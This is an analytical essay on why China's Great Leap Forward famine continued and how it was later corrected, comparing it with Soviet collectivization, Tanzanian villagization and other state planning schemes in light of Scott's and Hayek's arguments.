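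The central government had begun a limited retreat in the summer. It sent workers back to their villages and reduced food rations in the cities. It let families cook at home again and grow strips of sweet potatoes for themselves, and it sometimes ignored illegal trade in food. After the news from Xinyang, Mao sent colleagues into the countryside to investigate. He also asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw, which suggests that he no longer trusted the party's reports. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months of early 1961 in his native Hunan and found that the famine was real and that officials had reported false yields.

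Relief then came quickly. Grain imports rose from 66,000 tons in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961, and the state took less grain from the villages. Deaths fell to about 2.1 million that year, although the countryside was left with less grain on average than in any other year of the famine. The state was therefore able to save many of the hungry even with less food available. By these estimates, about 12 million of the famine's 17 million deaths occurred in 1960 and 1961, after the party had heard Peng's warning and punished him for it.

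### Admitting the error

The party first discussed its failure at length at the Seven Thousand Cadres Conference, held in Beijing in January and February 1962. Liu told the conference that in some places the disaster was 30 percent natural and 70 percent man-made. Mao accepted some responsibility, and for a time Liu and others took over much of the management of the economy. Fan and colleagues trace the Cultural Revolution, the mass campaign that Mao launched in 1966, partly to his wish to remove Liu. Liu, who died in detention in 1969, was eventually punished for his criticism even though he made it after the facts were known and many others at the conference agreed with him.

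Propaganda campaigns told the public that bad weather and corrupt local officials had caused the famine, and the government let peasants punish village leaders for it. The secrecy also misled foreigners. The Harvard economist Dwight Perkins wrote in 1969 that "few if any starved outright" (quoted in Ó Gráda, *The Ripple that Drowns?*, 2007).

In 1981, five years after Mao's death, the party adopted a resolution on its own history that called the Leap a serious mistake and the condemnation of Peng and his supporters entirely wrong. The resolution put the party's own errors first, ahead of natural disasters and the Soviet Union's cancellation of contracts, although *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) cites it as blaming mainly the weather. It did not give a death toll. The party had reversed the policy about two years after the first deaths, but it took more than twenty years to admit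 the mistake publicly.

### Why estimates of the deaths differ so much

Most estimates lie between 16.5 million and 45 million, but the death rates that the government later published imply a slightly lower figure. Ó Gráda calculates that, over the three famine years together, these rates were about 23 per thousand above the trend. In a population of 650 million that gives

0.023 × 650 million ≈ 15 million deaths

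But the published death rates for the 1950s are too low to fit what is known about life expectancy and infant mortality in China at the time, so officials must have failed to record many deaths, both before and during the famine. Demographers who correct for this arrive at totals of up to about 30 million. To do so, they have to guess what share of deaths went unrecorded in normal years, and whether that share rose in the famine, when the officials who kept the records were themselves hungry or frightened. According to Carl Riskin, one well-known estimate overstates the number of excess child deaths because of the level of normal child mortality it assumes.

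The estimate of 45 million deaths comes from the historian Frank Dikötter, who used party archives. Ó Gráda considers 25 million as plausible as 15 million. None of these totals includes the 30 million or more births that the famine prevented or postponed. Every estimate makes this the deadliest famine on record, so the uncertainty hardly affects the question of why the Leap continued. It matters more for studies of why some provinces lost more people than others, because those studies rely on the same records.

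### Why people starved where the most grain grew

Meng and colleagues estimate that in 1959, after procurement, the countryside kept enough grain to provide about 2,330 calories per person a day. They estimate that 1,871 calories would have supported heavy labour and healthy children, and that 804 would have kept most people alive. They count all the grain in the villages as food, though farmers also needed some for seed and animals, so the real margin was narrower. Even so, an equal division of the grain should have prevented mass death, so some villages must have kept far less than others.

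Across 19 provinces, Meng and colleagues found that those that grew more grain per head had higher death rates during the famine. In ordinary years, the two had no clear relation. Meng and colleagues estimated output from weather, land and population because officials had falsified the harvest figures. They then looked for the same pattern in 511 counties, using the 1990 census to see how many people born in each year had survived. Counties with better natural conditions for grain had unusually few survivors born in the famine years.

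The explanation lies in how the state set quotas for the food it took from farmers. Officials set each region's quota early in the year, based on an estimate of the coming harvest. Checking a harvest often took more than twelve months, so the estimate rested on figures at least two years old. The state aimed to take everything beyond what farmers needed to live and work, which meant taking a larger share from productive regions. The quota stayed the same even if the harvest was smaller than estimated.

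An invented case shows the effect. Suppose that one region expects to grow 400 kilograms of grain per person and another expects 250. The state plans to leave each of them 200, so it sets quotas of 200 and 50 kilograms. Then both harvests fall by 15 percent, to 340 and 212.5. The state collects its quotas anyway, and what remains is

first region: 340 − 200 = 140 kilograms

second region: 212.5 − 50 = 162.5 kilograms

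The better farmland now has the hungrier people. In general, a region that expects to grow *E* kilograms and loses a proportion *g* of its harvest keeps

200 − *g* × *E*

Farmers bear the whole shortfall, and a 15 percent drop removes more grain from a large harvest than from a small one. The case is fairly realistic, because an earlier version of the study, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (2010), found that output per head fell by 15 percent in 1959, with broadly similar percentage falls across provinces.

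The same numbers also show the limits of better information. A state that learned of the bad harvests in time but still collected 250 kilograms in total could leave each region about 151, which would help the first region and hurt the second. To leave both with 200, it would have to cut its collection to 152.5 kilograms, leaving less food for the cities or for export.

Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the famine's deaths. They measured how much death rates rose when harvests fell short of expectations, then compared the result with a hypothetical case in which no province fell short. The estimate is rough, and their main sample does not include Sichuan, where a very large number of people died.

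Ó Gráda's results fit the theory less well. Comparing 24 provinces, he found more deaths where incomes were lower and where crops had failed more badly, but measures of procurement explained little. The first finding need not contradict the theory, since a province with little industry could have low incomes and plenty of grain. The second is more awkward. Kasahara and Li suggest an answer, which is that a few dozen provinces provide too little variation to detect such effects. With county death records, they find that procurement mattered a great deal. They estimated how much lower excess deaths in 1960 would have been if various conditions in 1959 had stayed as they were in 1957:

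| Condition kept at its 1957 level | Reduction in 1960 excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Share of the harvest taken by the state | 61% |
| Grain output | 45% |
| Rules linking quotas to past and current harvests | 27% |
| Grain exports | 15% |
| Weather | 10% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because the same deaths are counted under several causes. People who starved after a poor harvest, for example, might have survived if the harvest had been better or if the state had taken less grain.

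### Why the harvest itself collapsed

The government blamed the fall in grain output on bad weather, which did play a part. An and colleagues estimated how each province's output depended on land, labour, weather and other inputs, including how well fed the farm workers were. They attributed 52 percent of the fall to excessive state procurement, which left people too hungry to work properly on the next year's crop. The transfer of workers and land away from farming accounted for 29 percent, communal dining for 17.5 percent and the weather for 16 percent. Greater use of machinery and other modern inputs offset about 16 percent of the fall.

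These shares are uncertain. In the 2005 version of their study, *The Great Leap Forward*, Li and Yang attribute 61 percent of the fall to procurement and the transfer of resources together, compared with 80 percent in the 2001 version. Other scholars give the weather a larger role. Ó Gráda cites an index by Y. Y. Kueh that attributes 72 percent of the shortfall in yields in 1960 to weather, and all of it in 1961, although Kueh also noted that similar weather in earlier years had done much less harm. Even if drought caused a poor harvest, it does not explain the government's decision to take more grain from it.

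The longer the leaders waited, the less grain they had to correct their mistake, because hunger reduced the next harvest. In the winter of 1959–60 starving villagers ate seed grain, and the survivors were too weak to farm well in the spring. Output fell by about another 15 percent in 1960, after the state had begun to take less grain.

### Careers and false reports

Provincial leaders could decide how much grain to take from their villages, and ambition influenced how much they took. James Kung and Shuo Chen (2011) compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who ranked lower and had no vote. Alternates had more to gain from promotion, and their provinces delivered more grain than expected. Meng and colleagues report that, by Kung and Chen's estimate, this political radicalism explains about 16 percent of the deaths.

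A leader who overstated the harvest also had to hand over grain to match the inflated figure. Fan and colleagues tried to find out whether such leaders deceived the central government or only told it what it already suspected. They could not observe what officials knew, so they inferred it from how officials distributed grain. Beijing decided how much grain left each province. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the remainder went back to hungry villages. If both levels knew where the famine was worst, both should have helped those places most.

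Using provincial records from 1954 to 1966 and four measures of the famine's severity, Fan and colleagues found that in 1959 provincial officials were already returning more grain to villages in the worst-hit provinces. The central government, however, did not reduce what it took from those provinces until 1961, and in 1959 it tended to demand more from provinces whose harvests had fallen further. Provincial leaders apparently knew about the famine, tried to limit it with the grain they controlled, and hid it from Beijing.

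This is good evidence about the provinces but weaker evidence about Beijing, because a government that knew of the famine and chose to do nothing would have left the same record as one that had never heard of it. To rule out the possibility that Beijing knew, Fan and colleagues rely on a judgement about Mao's motives. They argue that letting millions of peasants die would have been political suicide, and that he did change course once he learned the truth.

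### Where correction was possible

Provinces under the same national leadership had very different famines. Between 1958 and 1960 the death rate rose from 9.4 to 18.4 per thousand in Jiangsu, and from 12.3 to 68.6 in neighbouring Anhui. Ó Gráda notes that Anhui and Sichuan together had about one in six of China's people before the famine and nearly half of the excess deaths. Both had suffered repeated famines before and were poor even by Chinese standards, so they differed from other provinces in more than their leaders' zeal. Still, the gap between Anhui and Jiangsu suggests that Beijing's policies did not have to cause as many deaths as they did in Anhui.

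Jilin, which exaggerated its 1958 harvest least, had only a modest famine. It was also more industrial than most provinces, so honesty alone may not explain this.

Fewer people seem to have died where higher officials could check local claims. Kasahara and Li found that grain exports raised death rates less in counties near railways and in counties with more party members. They think provincial governments could confirm food shortages in these counties and reduce their quotas. Ó Gráda found a similar advantage for provinces with many party members, but suggests that the party may have sent more food to its strongest supporters. If so, fewer people died in those provinces mainly because of political connections rather than better information.

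Local leaders also tried a more basic remedy, household farming. In 1961 Zeng Xisheng, who as Anhui's party leader had pushed the Leap hard, let villages assign fields to individual households, which could keep what they produced above a quota. This gave farmers a reason to work and made them less dependent on the commune's stores. Mao tolerated it as a trial, and by the end of the year most of Anhui's villages had adopted it. In early 1962 the party dismissed Zeng and began ending the arrangement, and that summer Mao condemned household farming in general. Anhui's farmers revived it only after his death. A province could therefore discover a remedy and spread it within months, but it could not keep it against Mao's wishes, and no other province could safely copy it.

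### Did the leaders not know, not care, or not manage to respond?

Historians and economists offer three main explanations for why the Leap wasn't stopped sooner. The leaders may not have known about the famine, they may have known and refused to act, or the planning system may have been too slow to respond. These explanations differ on whether better information would have been enough to end the Leap sooner.

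If the system took a year to check a report, the report could not help villagers whose grain would run out in three months. Fan and colleagues object that the system had not always been so slow. After the floods of 1954, the state cut its procurement in Hubei from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million and sent food there. Quotas generally fell where harvests fell, except in 1959 and 1960. Kasahara and Li likewise find that procurement became much less flexible during the Leap. So some of the rigidity came from the politics of those years. Mao had sent many statisticians away for re-education after a purge in 1957, and he had cut the meetings of the party's top committee from two a week to six a year.

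China later made the system safer, though not much faster, by taking less grain. The state took almost 30 percent of the harvest in 1960 and about 10 percent by 1965. Quotas still depended on old figures, but farmers now kept enough to survive a bad forecast. In the invented case above, if the state had planned to leave 250 kilograms per person instead of 200, the same fall in output would have left the two regions with 190 and 212.5 kilograms per person. Leaders can leave such a margin without any news from the villages, as long as they accept that their estimates may be wrong.

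There is strong evidence that the leaders were badly misinformed. They sowed less grain in 1959 and exported record amounts, which they probably would not have done if they had known how small the harvest was. Their quick response in 1961 also suggests that they could change their minds when they learned the truth. On this view, a free press, honest statistics or even open grain markets might have ended the famine a year or more earlier.

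Other historians think the leaders knew enough. Zhou (2016) draws on state archives in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* to argue that the Leap's failure was soon evident and that officials deliberately ignored it. Dikötter writes in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* that Mao received many reports of the horror but still pressed for more grain. He quotes Mao telling a meeting in Shanghai in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat. Other historians say Mao was talking about cutting the number of industrial projects and used starvation as a metaphor, so the remark is poor evidence that he accepted a famine. But if Dikötter is right about the reports, more of them would have achieved little, and only someone able to overrule or replace Mao could have stopped the Leap.

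The Lushan conference is evidence that ignorance alone does not explain the delay. By July 1959 Mao had heard from his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, that the harvest figures were false, and he knew the Leap was in trouble because he had begun to lower its targets. He probably did not know that millions would die, but he knew enough to order the kind of investigation he ordered in late 1960. Instead he punished Peng, and after that the information he received was less honest. The leadership's ignorance in 1960 was therefore largely a result of its earlier refusal to listen. More accurate reports would probably have saved many lives that year, but Mao had given officials good reason not to send them.

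## Were the failures of grand state planning schemes due to central power?

The Great Leap Forward resembled other attempts by twentieth-century governments to redesign the countryside from above. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the Yale political scientist James C. Scott grouped it with Soviet collectivization and the forced resettlement of farmers in Tanzania, Mozambique and Ethiopia. Scott thought the people behind many such schemes had sincerely wanted to improve lives, so he tried to explain why the results were so bad. Central power is only part of his explanation.

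### What officials can see from the capital

Officials have to know who lives where and what they own before they can tax people, conscript them or send them relief. Local customs are usually too varied to record, so governments simplified them. They gave people permanent surnames, standardized weights and measures, and drew maps that assigned each plot of land to an owner. Scott calls a society "legible" when officials can get this kind of information from a distance. He doesn't think legibility is bad in itself, since public health measures and poor relief also depend on it.

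Relying on records becomes dangerous when officials forget how much the records leave out. Farmers know things about their own land that no survey contains and they would struggle to write down. Scott calls this practical knowledge *mētis*, a Greek word for skill gained by experience. In the lower Shire Valley, in what is now Malawi, British colonial officials told farmers to pile their soil into ridges to prevent erosion, and the farmers resisted. Later research supported the farmers. On sandy soil, the ridges tended to wash out into larger gullies in the rainy season. In the dry season, they dried out quickly and made white ants more likely to attack the roots.

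### Four conditions for disaster

Scott argues that the worst disasters required four conditions at once. The state had to have imposed an administrative order on society, which let officials try to rearrange it. Those officials had to believe in what he calls high modernism, an overconfident faith that experts can redesign society on scientific principles. The state had to be authoritarian and willing to use force, and civil society had to be too weak to resist, as it often is after a war or revolution.

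Legibility and high modernism help explain why a government adopts a bad plan, while an authoritarian state and a weak civil society help explain why nobody stops it. The division is rough, because each condition contributes to both the error and the failure to correct it. A ruler who needs nobody's consent can apply a plan to a whole country at once, which makes the original error larger. Correction is also delayed when planners think farmers are ignorant and treat their complaints as further proof of it.

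Scott considers representative institutions by far the most important barrier to grand state planning schemes, and he cites Sen's work on famine in support. Governments that face elections have to adapt their plans to local opinion or risk losing office. He adds that many liberals believe that the state should leave private life alone and that the economy is too complex for anyone to manage in detail.

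A post on the Progress Forum, *a review of seeing like a state in six tweets*, argues that Scott's book should have been mainly a critique of authoritarianism. It compares his list of causes to an explanation of wildfires that names dry brush, drought, strong winds and a committed arsonist, as if all four were alike. Schemes based on the same beliefs but backed by different amounts of force give some idea of who is right.

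### Soviet collectivization and the famine of 1932–33

Stalin wanted grain to feed the growing industrial cities and to pay for imported machinery. In 1928 the state offered peasants about a fifth of the market price, and when they held back their grain, the state sent police to take it. In late 1929 the party decided to merge the country's small farms into collectives, where it could control the harvest more easily. Stalin also believed in large mechanized farms and at first favoured "grain factories" of 125,000 to 250,000 acres. Scott describes how planners in one western district divided 80,000 hectares on a map into 32 equal squares and made each a collective farm, ignoring the villages, rivers and swamps inside them.

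The first signs of failure came within months. Peasants rebelled, and many slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, so the country eventually lost more than half its livestock. In March 1930, with the spring sowing in danger, Stalin blamed overzealous local officials and let people leave the collectives. Most member households soon left. The party resumed the campaign that autumn. Its leaders could evidently notice trouble and retreat when the next harvest depended on it, but they regarded the retreat as temporary.

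After a poor harvest in 1932, the state demanded more grain than many villages could spare. Ukrainian officials asked for lower quotas, and Moscow cut them several times, but not by enough. Meanwhile, search parties took food from people's homes. In January 1933 the government barred peasants from leaving Ukraine and the nearby Kuban region to look for food. That spring the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to Stalin that peasants along the Don were close to starvation. Stalin sent the district some grain but replied that its farmers were waging a "quiet" war against Soviet power.

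The famine eased after the 1933 harvest. Most recent estimates put the death toll between about 5 and 9 million, and Soviet officials did not publicly acknowledge the famine until 1987. The collective farms lasted about sixty years, although for half a century their yields of many crops were no better than those of the 1920s.

Ignorance of local conditions explains much of the bad farming but probably not most of the deaths. In *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024) find that Ukraine grew enough food in 1932 to avoid a famine. Across Soviet regions, mortality was unrelated to how productive the land was, whereas in China more people died where more grain grew. Soviet mortality rose with the share of ethnic Ukrainians in the population, even outside Ukraine. The state also took more grain from regions with more Ukrainians and left them with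 less, and its limits on migration made the famine worse. In an earlier version, Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2021) estimated that bias against Ukrainians explains up to 92 percent of famine deaths in Ukraine, and that about half of this effect came from centrally planned procurement.

The estimate depends on how well the study separates ethnicity from other differences between regions, such as how fiercely peasants had fought collectivization. Either way, better reports from the villages would have done little to help people the government was willing to starve. Scott calls collectivization a qualified success for the state because it let officials take grain and control the countryside. Much of what looks like a policy error was therefore acceptable to Stalin, which is one reason he never reversed collectivization.

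### Villagization in Tanzania

Julius Nyerere, who led Tanzania from independence, had gentler aims. About 11 million of the country's 12 million rural people lived in scattered homes, and he wanted them in villages where the state could provide schools, clinics, clean water and tractors. He also hoped they would farm partly in common. At first he insisted that moving be voluntary, and few people moved.

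Tanzania already had villages like those Nyerere described. Young party activists in the remote Ruvuma area had been starting them since 1960, and fifteen belonged to an association that ran its own projects. Nyerere held one of them up as a model. But when officials ordered each family to grow an acre of tobacco, the villagers protested because they thought the crop took too much work for no profit. In 1968 the ruling party banned the association and seized its assets. Two years later, the government ordered everyone in the dry Dodoma region into villages. It removed a local party chairman who sided with villagers who objected, and put him under house arrest.

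In December 1973 Nyerere made living in villages compulsory nationwide. Planners had spent only a day on each village in Dodoma, and now they had even less time. Soldiers and militia moved people in trucks and burned many of their houses to stop them from returning. According to Scott, about 60 percent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuited to permanent farming. Many farmers also lived too far from their fields to protect the crops from pests.

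Food production fell, and Tanzania imported large amounts of food between 1973 and 1975. Nyerere said the money spent on these imports would have bought every family a cow. Scott blames villagization for the shortage, but the national order came only at the end of 1973, and there was also a drought in those years, so villagization can explain only part of it.

Nyerere heard about the violence and publicly regretted it, but he said it was absurd to call such cases typical, and he continued the campaign. He followed its progress largely through figures from officials, who competed to report quick results, as Chinese officials had. According to these figures, the number of people in villages rose from 2 million in 1973 to 13 million a few years later. Scott says at least 5 million people moved. Part of the difference may be due to officials relabelling existing settlements.

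Tanzania's mass removals ended in 1976, but the government still required communal farms in its 1978 plan and didn't begin to encourage private farming again until the early 1980s. By then farmers had corrected much of the error themselves. Some had fled the villages, and many neglected the communal fields until local officials divided them into household plots. Scott thinks the campaign did far less damage than Soviet collectivization partly because the state was too weak to stop this resistance and unwilling to use Stalin's methods against it. Both countries had one-party rule and officials who distrusted peasant farming, so the difference in force seems to have mattered a great deal.

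The communal fields also suggest that lack of knowledge was not the whole problem. The same farmers who did badly there did better on their private plots, where they could keep what they grew. The political scientist Russell Hardin argued on similar grounds that Soviet collectivization failed because it gave people no reason to work. The evidence does not fully separate lack of knowledge from lack of incentive, because officials usually chose the communal crops and often chose the wrong ones.

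### German forests

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared that wood was running out. They counted the trees on sample plots, calculated how much timber a standard tree contained, and drew up tables for estimating the yield of a whole forest. Foresters then began to make the forests fit the tables by clearing the undergrowth and replacing old mixed woodland with rows of trees of the same age, mostly Norway spruce or Scotch pine. Peasants lost grazing, food and medicines, but the supply of timber recovered and the profits were excellent.

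The trouble appeared only in the second crop. A crop could take eighty years to mature, and the first had grown well by using up soil that the old forest had built over centuries. Without fallen wood and the insects, birds and mammals that had lived there, the soil grew thinner. Storms and pests also did more damage where all the trees were alike. Scott quotes a forester who put the eventual loss of production at 20 to 30 percent.

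Even an owner who had foreseen this might have planted spruce. Suppose that the second crop loses a quarter of its value, eighty years later, and that the owner discounts future income by 3 percent a year. The loss then counts today as

0.25 ÷ 1.03⁸⁰ ≈ 0.023

or about 2.3 percent of one crop, which the higher profits of the first could easily outweigh.

German foresters were among the first to recognize the damage. They put up nest boxes, reintroduced spiders and raised ant colonies, which schoolchildren looked after, but in most places they kept planting a single kind of conifer. The forester Karl Gayer was recommending mixed forests in 1886, but many German states did not adopt large programmes to restore them until a century later. By then Germany had been a monarchy, a republic, a dictatorship and a democracy. Foresters in France, Britain and the United States had also adopted the German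 approach. Concentrated power therefore explains little about this error, which lasted because the harm was slow to appear and trees take a long time to replace.

### The same beliefs under elected governments

American and Soviet experts held very similar views about how to grow wheat. In Montana, Thomas Campbell ran an enormous mechanized farm with money from the bank J. P. Morgan. A drought in its second year, followed by the end of government price supports, cost the bank $1 million. Soviet visitors admired the farm so much that they offered Campbell a million acres. He declined, but three other Americans spent two weeks in a Chicago hotel room in 1928 planning a giant Soviet wheat farm, which also failed economically.

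The historian Deborah Fitzgerald, whom Scott draws on, writes that American experts saw the Soviet farms as a chance to try ideas that would have alarmed farmers at home. In 1930 two American economists proposed a corporation that would take in every farm in the United States, but no government could have forced farmers to join it. High modernist beliefs were thus common in both countries, but the Soviet state imposed them on tens of millions of peasants, while in the United States investors lost money on them.

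Britain's groundnut scheme was a larger test, because an elected government paid for it. After the Second World War Britain was short of cooking fat, so the Labour government agreed to clear about 3 million acres of bush in Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, to grow peanuts. The planners surveyed the land in nine weeks, much of it from the air, and ran no trials. They did not know that the clay soil set hard in the dry season, that the rainfall was unreliable or that their machines were unsuitable. By 1950 they had cleared less than a tenth of the land and harvested fewer nuts than they had sown.

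The opposition attacked the scheme in Parliament, and the press followed its troubles closely. Ministers defended it through the February 1950 general election, which they narrowly won, but cancelled it in January 1951 after four years, writing off about £36 million. Elections had not improved the plan, but they made its cost hard to hide. It probably mattered that British taxpayers funded the scheme, because the people of Tanganyika had no vote in Britain. The scheme was also easier to abandon than collective farming, because no government depended on it for food or for control of its own population.

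American urban renewal lasted much longer. Under the Housing Act of 1949, the federal government paid most of the net cost when cities bought and cleared areas they considered slums and resold the land to developers. By the mid-1960s cities had displaced at least 300,000 families, disproportionately Black, and many of the cheap homes they demolished were not replaced. Congress ended the programme only in 1974.

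Resistance could stop individual projects quickly. In 1961 New York City proposed renewal for part of the West Village. The writer Jane Jacobs and her neighbours there organized against the plan, and the city dropped it within about a year. Poorer neighbourhoods had less influence and usually lost. Scott's condition of a civil society too weak to resist can therefore hold for some groups in a country with free elections. Urban renewal did lasting harm to communities, but it did not cause deaths on the scale of the Soviet famine, and displaced families could at least move elsewhere.

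These cases partly support the critic who wanted Scott to put more emphasis on authoritarianism. Governments of every kind adopted overconfident plans. Unchecked power had more effect on how far the plans spread and how forcefully they were imposed than on whether they were adopted. Its effect on how long they lasted is less consistent, since urban renewal outlasted compulsory villagization.

### Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge

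The economist Friedrich Hayek had explained much earlier why central planners would make such mistakes. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the facts an economy depends on are never all in one place. A shipper knows which vessel will sail half-empty next week, and a manager knows which machine is idle today. Planners cannot collect these facts and then issue orders, because producing statistics means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may decide what should be done. The facts also change quickly. Hayek concluded that the people who know the local circumstances should make the decisions.

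Those people also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought they could learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Users all over the world then use less tin or switch to something else, and few of them need to know why it became scarce.

DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, complained that Scott had repeated this argument without saying so. DeLong, an economist who calls himself a liberal Keynesian and a social democrat, pointed out that Scott's book mentions Hayek several times but never his 1945 essay. He suspected that Scott feared looking like a free-market supporter. Cato Unbound's *Of Hayek and Rubber Tomatoes* (2010) also places the book firmly in Hayek's tradition, but notes that Scott rejects Hayek's policies.

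The two arguments overlap but lead to different remedies. *Markets and Metis* contrasts Hayek, whose criticism of planning leads him to the price system, with Scott, who thinks capitalist markets also simplify the world in harmful ways. A price reduces everything about a product to one number, and people without money have no influence on it. DeLong thought Scott had not demonstrated this claim. He argued that shoppers buy tasteless tomatoes because they are cheap, and that when a firm ignores its workers' skills, better firms take its customers. Farrell (2007) replied in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek* that Scott's book gives partly compelling reasons for disagreeing with Hayek, although he wished Scott had developed them further.

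The German forests give Scott some support, because owners planted spruce for profit and made money from it for decades. Competition could not correct the mistake quickly because a rival needed eighty years to grow a better forest. DeLong's reply works better for products that firms can change in a season.

Hayek's argument applies to any central plan, whether or not voters can remove the planners, and the groundnut scheme fits it well. But it does little to explain failures under rulers who receive the necessary information and reject it. Sholokhov's letter reached Stalin, and Nyerere knew how the Ruvuma villages worked before his party closed their association.

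### Did Scott choose only the failures?

The political scientist David Laitin objected that Scott's evidence was selective, since an author with all of history to choose from can easily find cases that fit his argument. Scott had drafted a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a huge programme of dams and regional development under an elected American government, but cut it to shorten the book.

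The objection is weaker against Scott's claim that a disaster requires all four conditions. Disasters are the right cases for testing that claim, because a disaster that lacked one of the conditions would count against it. But a list of disasters cannot show how often states that meet all four conditions fail, because it leaves out their successes.

The Soviet government made smallpox vaccination compulsory in 1919 and had eliminated the disease within its borders by 1936, three years after the famine. The same authoritarian state, with the same weak civil society, could carry out a central plan very well when the plan was sound. The World Health Organization later led a worldwide campaign, which it intensified in 1967, when smallpox was still killing perhaps 2 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

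Defenders of Scott can reply that he explicitly makes no blanket case against bureaucratic planning or even high modernism, and that he lists public health among the things legibility makes possible. The worldwide smallpox campaign also learned from local experience. Its original plan relied on vaccinating most of the population. In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, a team that was short of vaccine instead found each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it. The method worked so well that it spread to other countries. However, vaccinators in South Asia sometimes used force in the campaign's final years, which limits this reply.

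The same organization had less success against malaria. In 1955 it began a campaign that relied heavily on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT, and in 1969 it gave up the goal of eradicating the disease worldwide. Smallpox vaccine works in much the same way in everyone, and the disease causes a rash that anyone can recognize. The spread of malaria depends on which mosquitoes live in a place, whether they have become resistant to the insecticide and where people sleep, so a uniform plan left out many more of the conditions that mattered.

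## How have centralized states reversed large errors, and how much depends on the ruler?

The Soviet Union kept its collective farms for about sixty years, but China broke up its communes and returned to household farming within about eight years of Mao's death in September 1976. That change had to wait for a ruler to die, unlike China's later reversals of two other policies that did great harm. Chinese leaders ended the one-child policy in 2015, long after the leaders who introduced it had gone, and Xi Jinping abandoned zero-COVID in December 2022, only weeks after defending it.

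### Household farming after Mao

When Mao died in 1976, there had been evidence against collective farming for years. Household plots had spread across Anhui in 1961 before he stopped them, and in 1977 China grew about as much grain per person as it had in 1957. Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, still kept the communes, and even the December 1978 meeting that made Deng Xiaoping the dominant leader left the ban on household farming in place.

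A drought in Anhui set off the change. In the autumn of 1978 the province's party leader, Wan Li, let villages lend land to families so they could plant crops before winter. Eighteen families in the village of Xiaogang secretly divided their fields and promised to raise the children of any village leader who went to prison for it. Wan protected villages that divided their land this way.

Chen, Li and Zhu (2025), in *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China*, used the official chronicles of more than 2,500 counties to track the spread of household farming. About 10 percent of counties had tried it in 1978, and nearly 70 percent had by 1980. Beijing allowed the practice in poor and remote areas in September 1980 and endorsed it nationwide in 1982. A county counts as soon as its chronicle mentions one case, so the county figures show how widely the practice had spread across the country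 rather than how many farmers used it. Justin Yifu Lin's *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (1992) counts production teams, the small groups that farmed together, and puts the share using household farming at 14 percent in 1980 and 98 percent in 1983.

China's grain output rose from 305 million tons in 1978 to 407 million in 1984. Lin credited the switch from communes to household farming with about half of the growth in farm output over those years. The state also paid farmers more for their crops, and some scholars give more of the credit to irrigation and machinery from the commune era. Sun and Chen tested that view with provincial data from 1970 to 1987. Earlier weather shocks had pushed some provinces towards the reform, and Sun and Chen used these shocks to separate its effect from other causes. They still found a significant benefit from household farming.

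China's reversal of collective farming also weakened village health care, which the communes had paid for. The share of villages with a cooperative medical scheme fell from about 90 percent in the late 1970s to about 5 percent in the mid-1980s.

Once the first villages had acted, the country changed over in about five years. But Zeng Xisheng had lost his post after allowing the same remedy in Anhui in 1961, whereas Wan Li became a vice premier. The difference in their careers is fairly good evidence that much depended on who ruled in Beijing.

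### Experiments under central control

In *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008), the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann argues that the party turned this sort of toleration into a method, which he calls "experimentation under hierarchy". A ministry chooses a few places to try a policy, and their governments write local plans for it. The ministry may add more places in later waves, and eventually it either makes the policy national or quietly lets it lapse. If the policy is bad, it harms a few counties instead of the whole country. National leaders protect officials who try something new, but they also decide which results count.

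Heilmann (2009), in *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty*, attributed China's adaptability to its combination of wide experimentation and long-term priorities. He thought this approach succeeded where political elites could benefit from new businesses, but largely failed to provide social goods, which would have required pressure from society as well as enforcement from Beijing.

Chen and colleagues think this account gives Beijing too much credit, since household farming and several other reforms spread before the centre had approved them. These reforms tended to start in counties far from a railway, where members of the party's top committee seldom went. Those counties had been more exposed in the famine, but their remoteness now made it easier to try something forbidden. Meng (2025), in *Demystifying the complexity of institutional change*, takes a middle position, arguing that neither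 the farmers nor the leadership alone brought about the return to household farming. On any of these accounts, the change needed leaders who would tolerate disobedience. In November 1980 Hu Yaobang, a senior ally of Deng, told local governments that they could debate the centre's wrong decisions, as Peng Dehuai had tried to do in 1959.

Official policy trials are less informative than they appear because the trial sites are often unrepresentative. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) collected 633 trials from government documents issued between 1980 and 2020. Under the central government's guidelines, trial sites should be representative, but in 80.7 percent of the trials the chosen places were richer on average than the others. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to politics. Local leaders with a good chance of promotion joined more trials, and when a new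 minister took office, the provinces where he had worked received 28.8 percent more trials. The government also avoided places with recent unrest.

Local leaders then worked to make the trials succeed. During a trial, they spent about 5 percent more on the policy area being tested, but leaders elsewhere did not increase spending in this way when the policy became national. On average, a policy's effect on local growth shrank by 74 percent when it was extended beyond the trial sites. If a policy seemed to add one percentage point to growth in the trial, Beijing should have expected about a quarter of a point in the rest of the country.

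Beijing does not seem to have made that correction in full. During a trial, some counties earned unusually large sums from land sales because of their terrain and national interest rates, which were unrelated to the policy being tested. If a county's land revenue doubled for these reasons, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally. The government apparently mistook some of the effect of the extra money for the effect of the policy.

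Even so, about 46 percent of the trials never led to a national policy, so they did screen out some policies. One trial gave counties more control over their finances. Richer counties gained and poorer ones lost, and Wang and Yang calculate that the net effect across the country would have been about zero. The first sites were rich, but later waves included poorer counties, and in 2015 the government ended the trial without making it national policy. Slow testing may have prevented a national mistake here. Wang and Yang do not estimate how China would have done without trials, and it might well have done worse.

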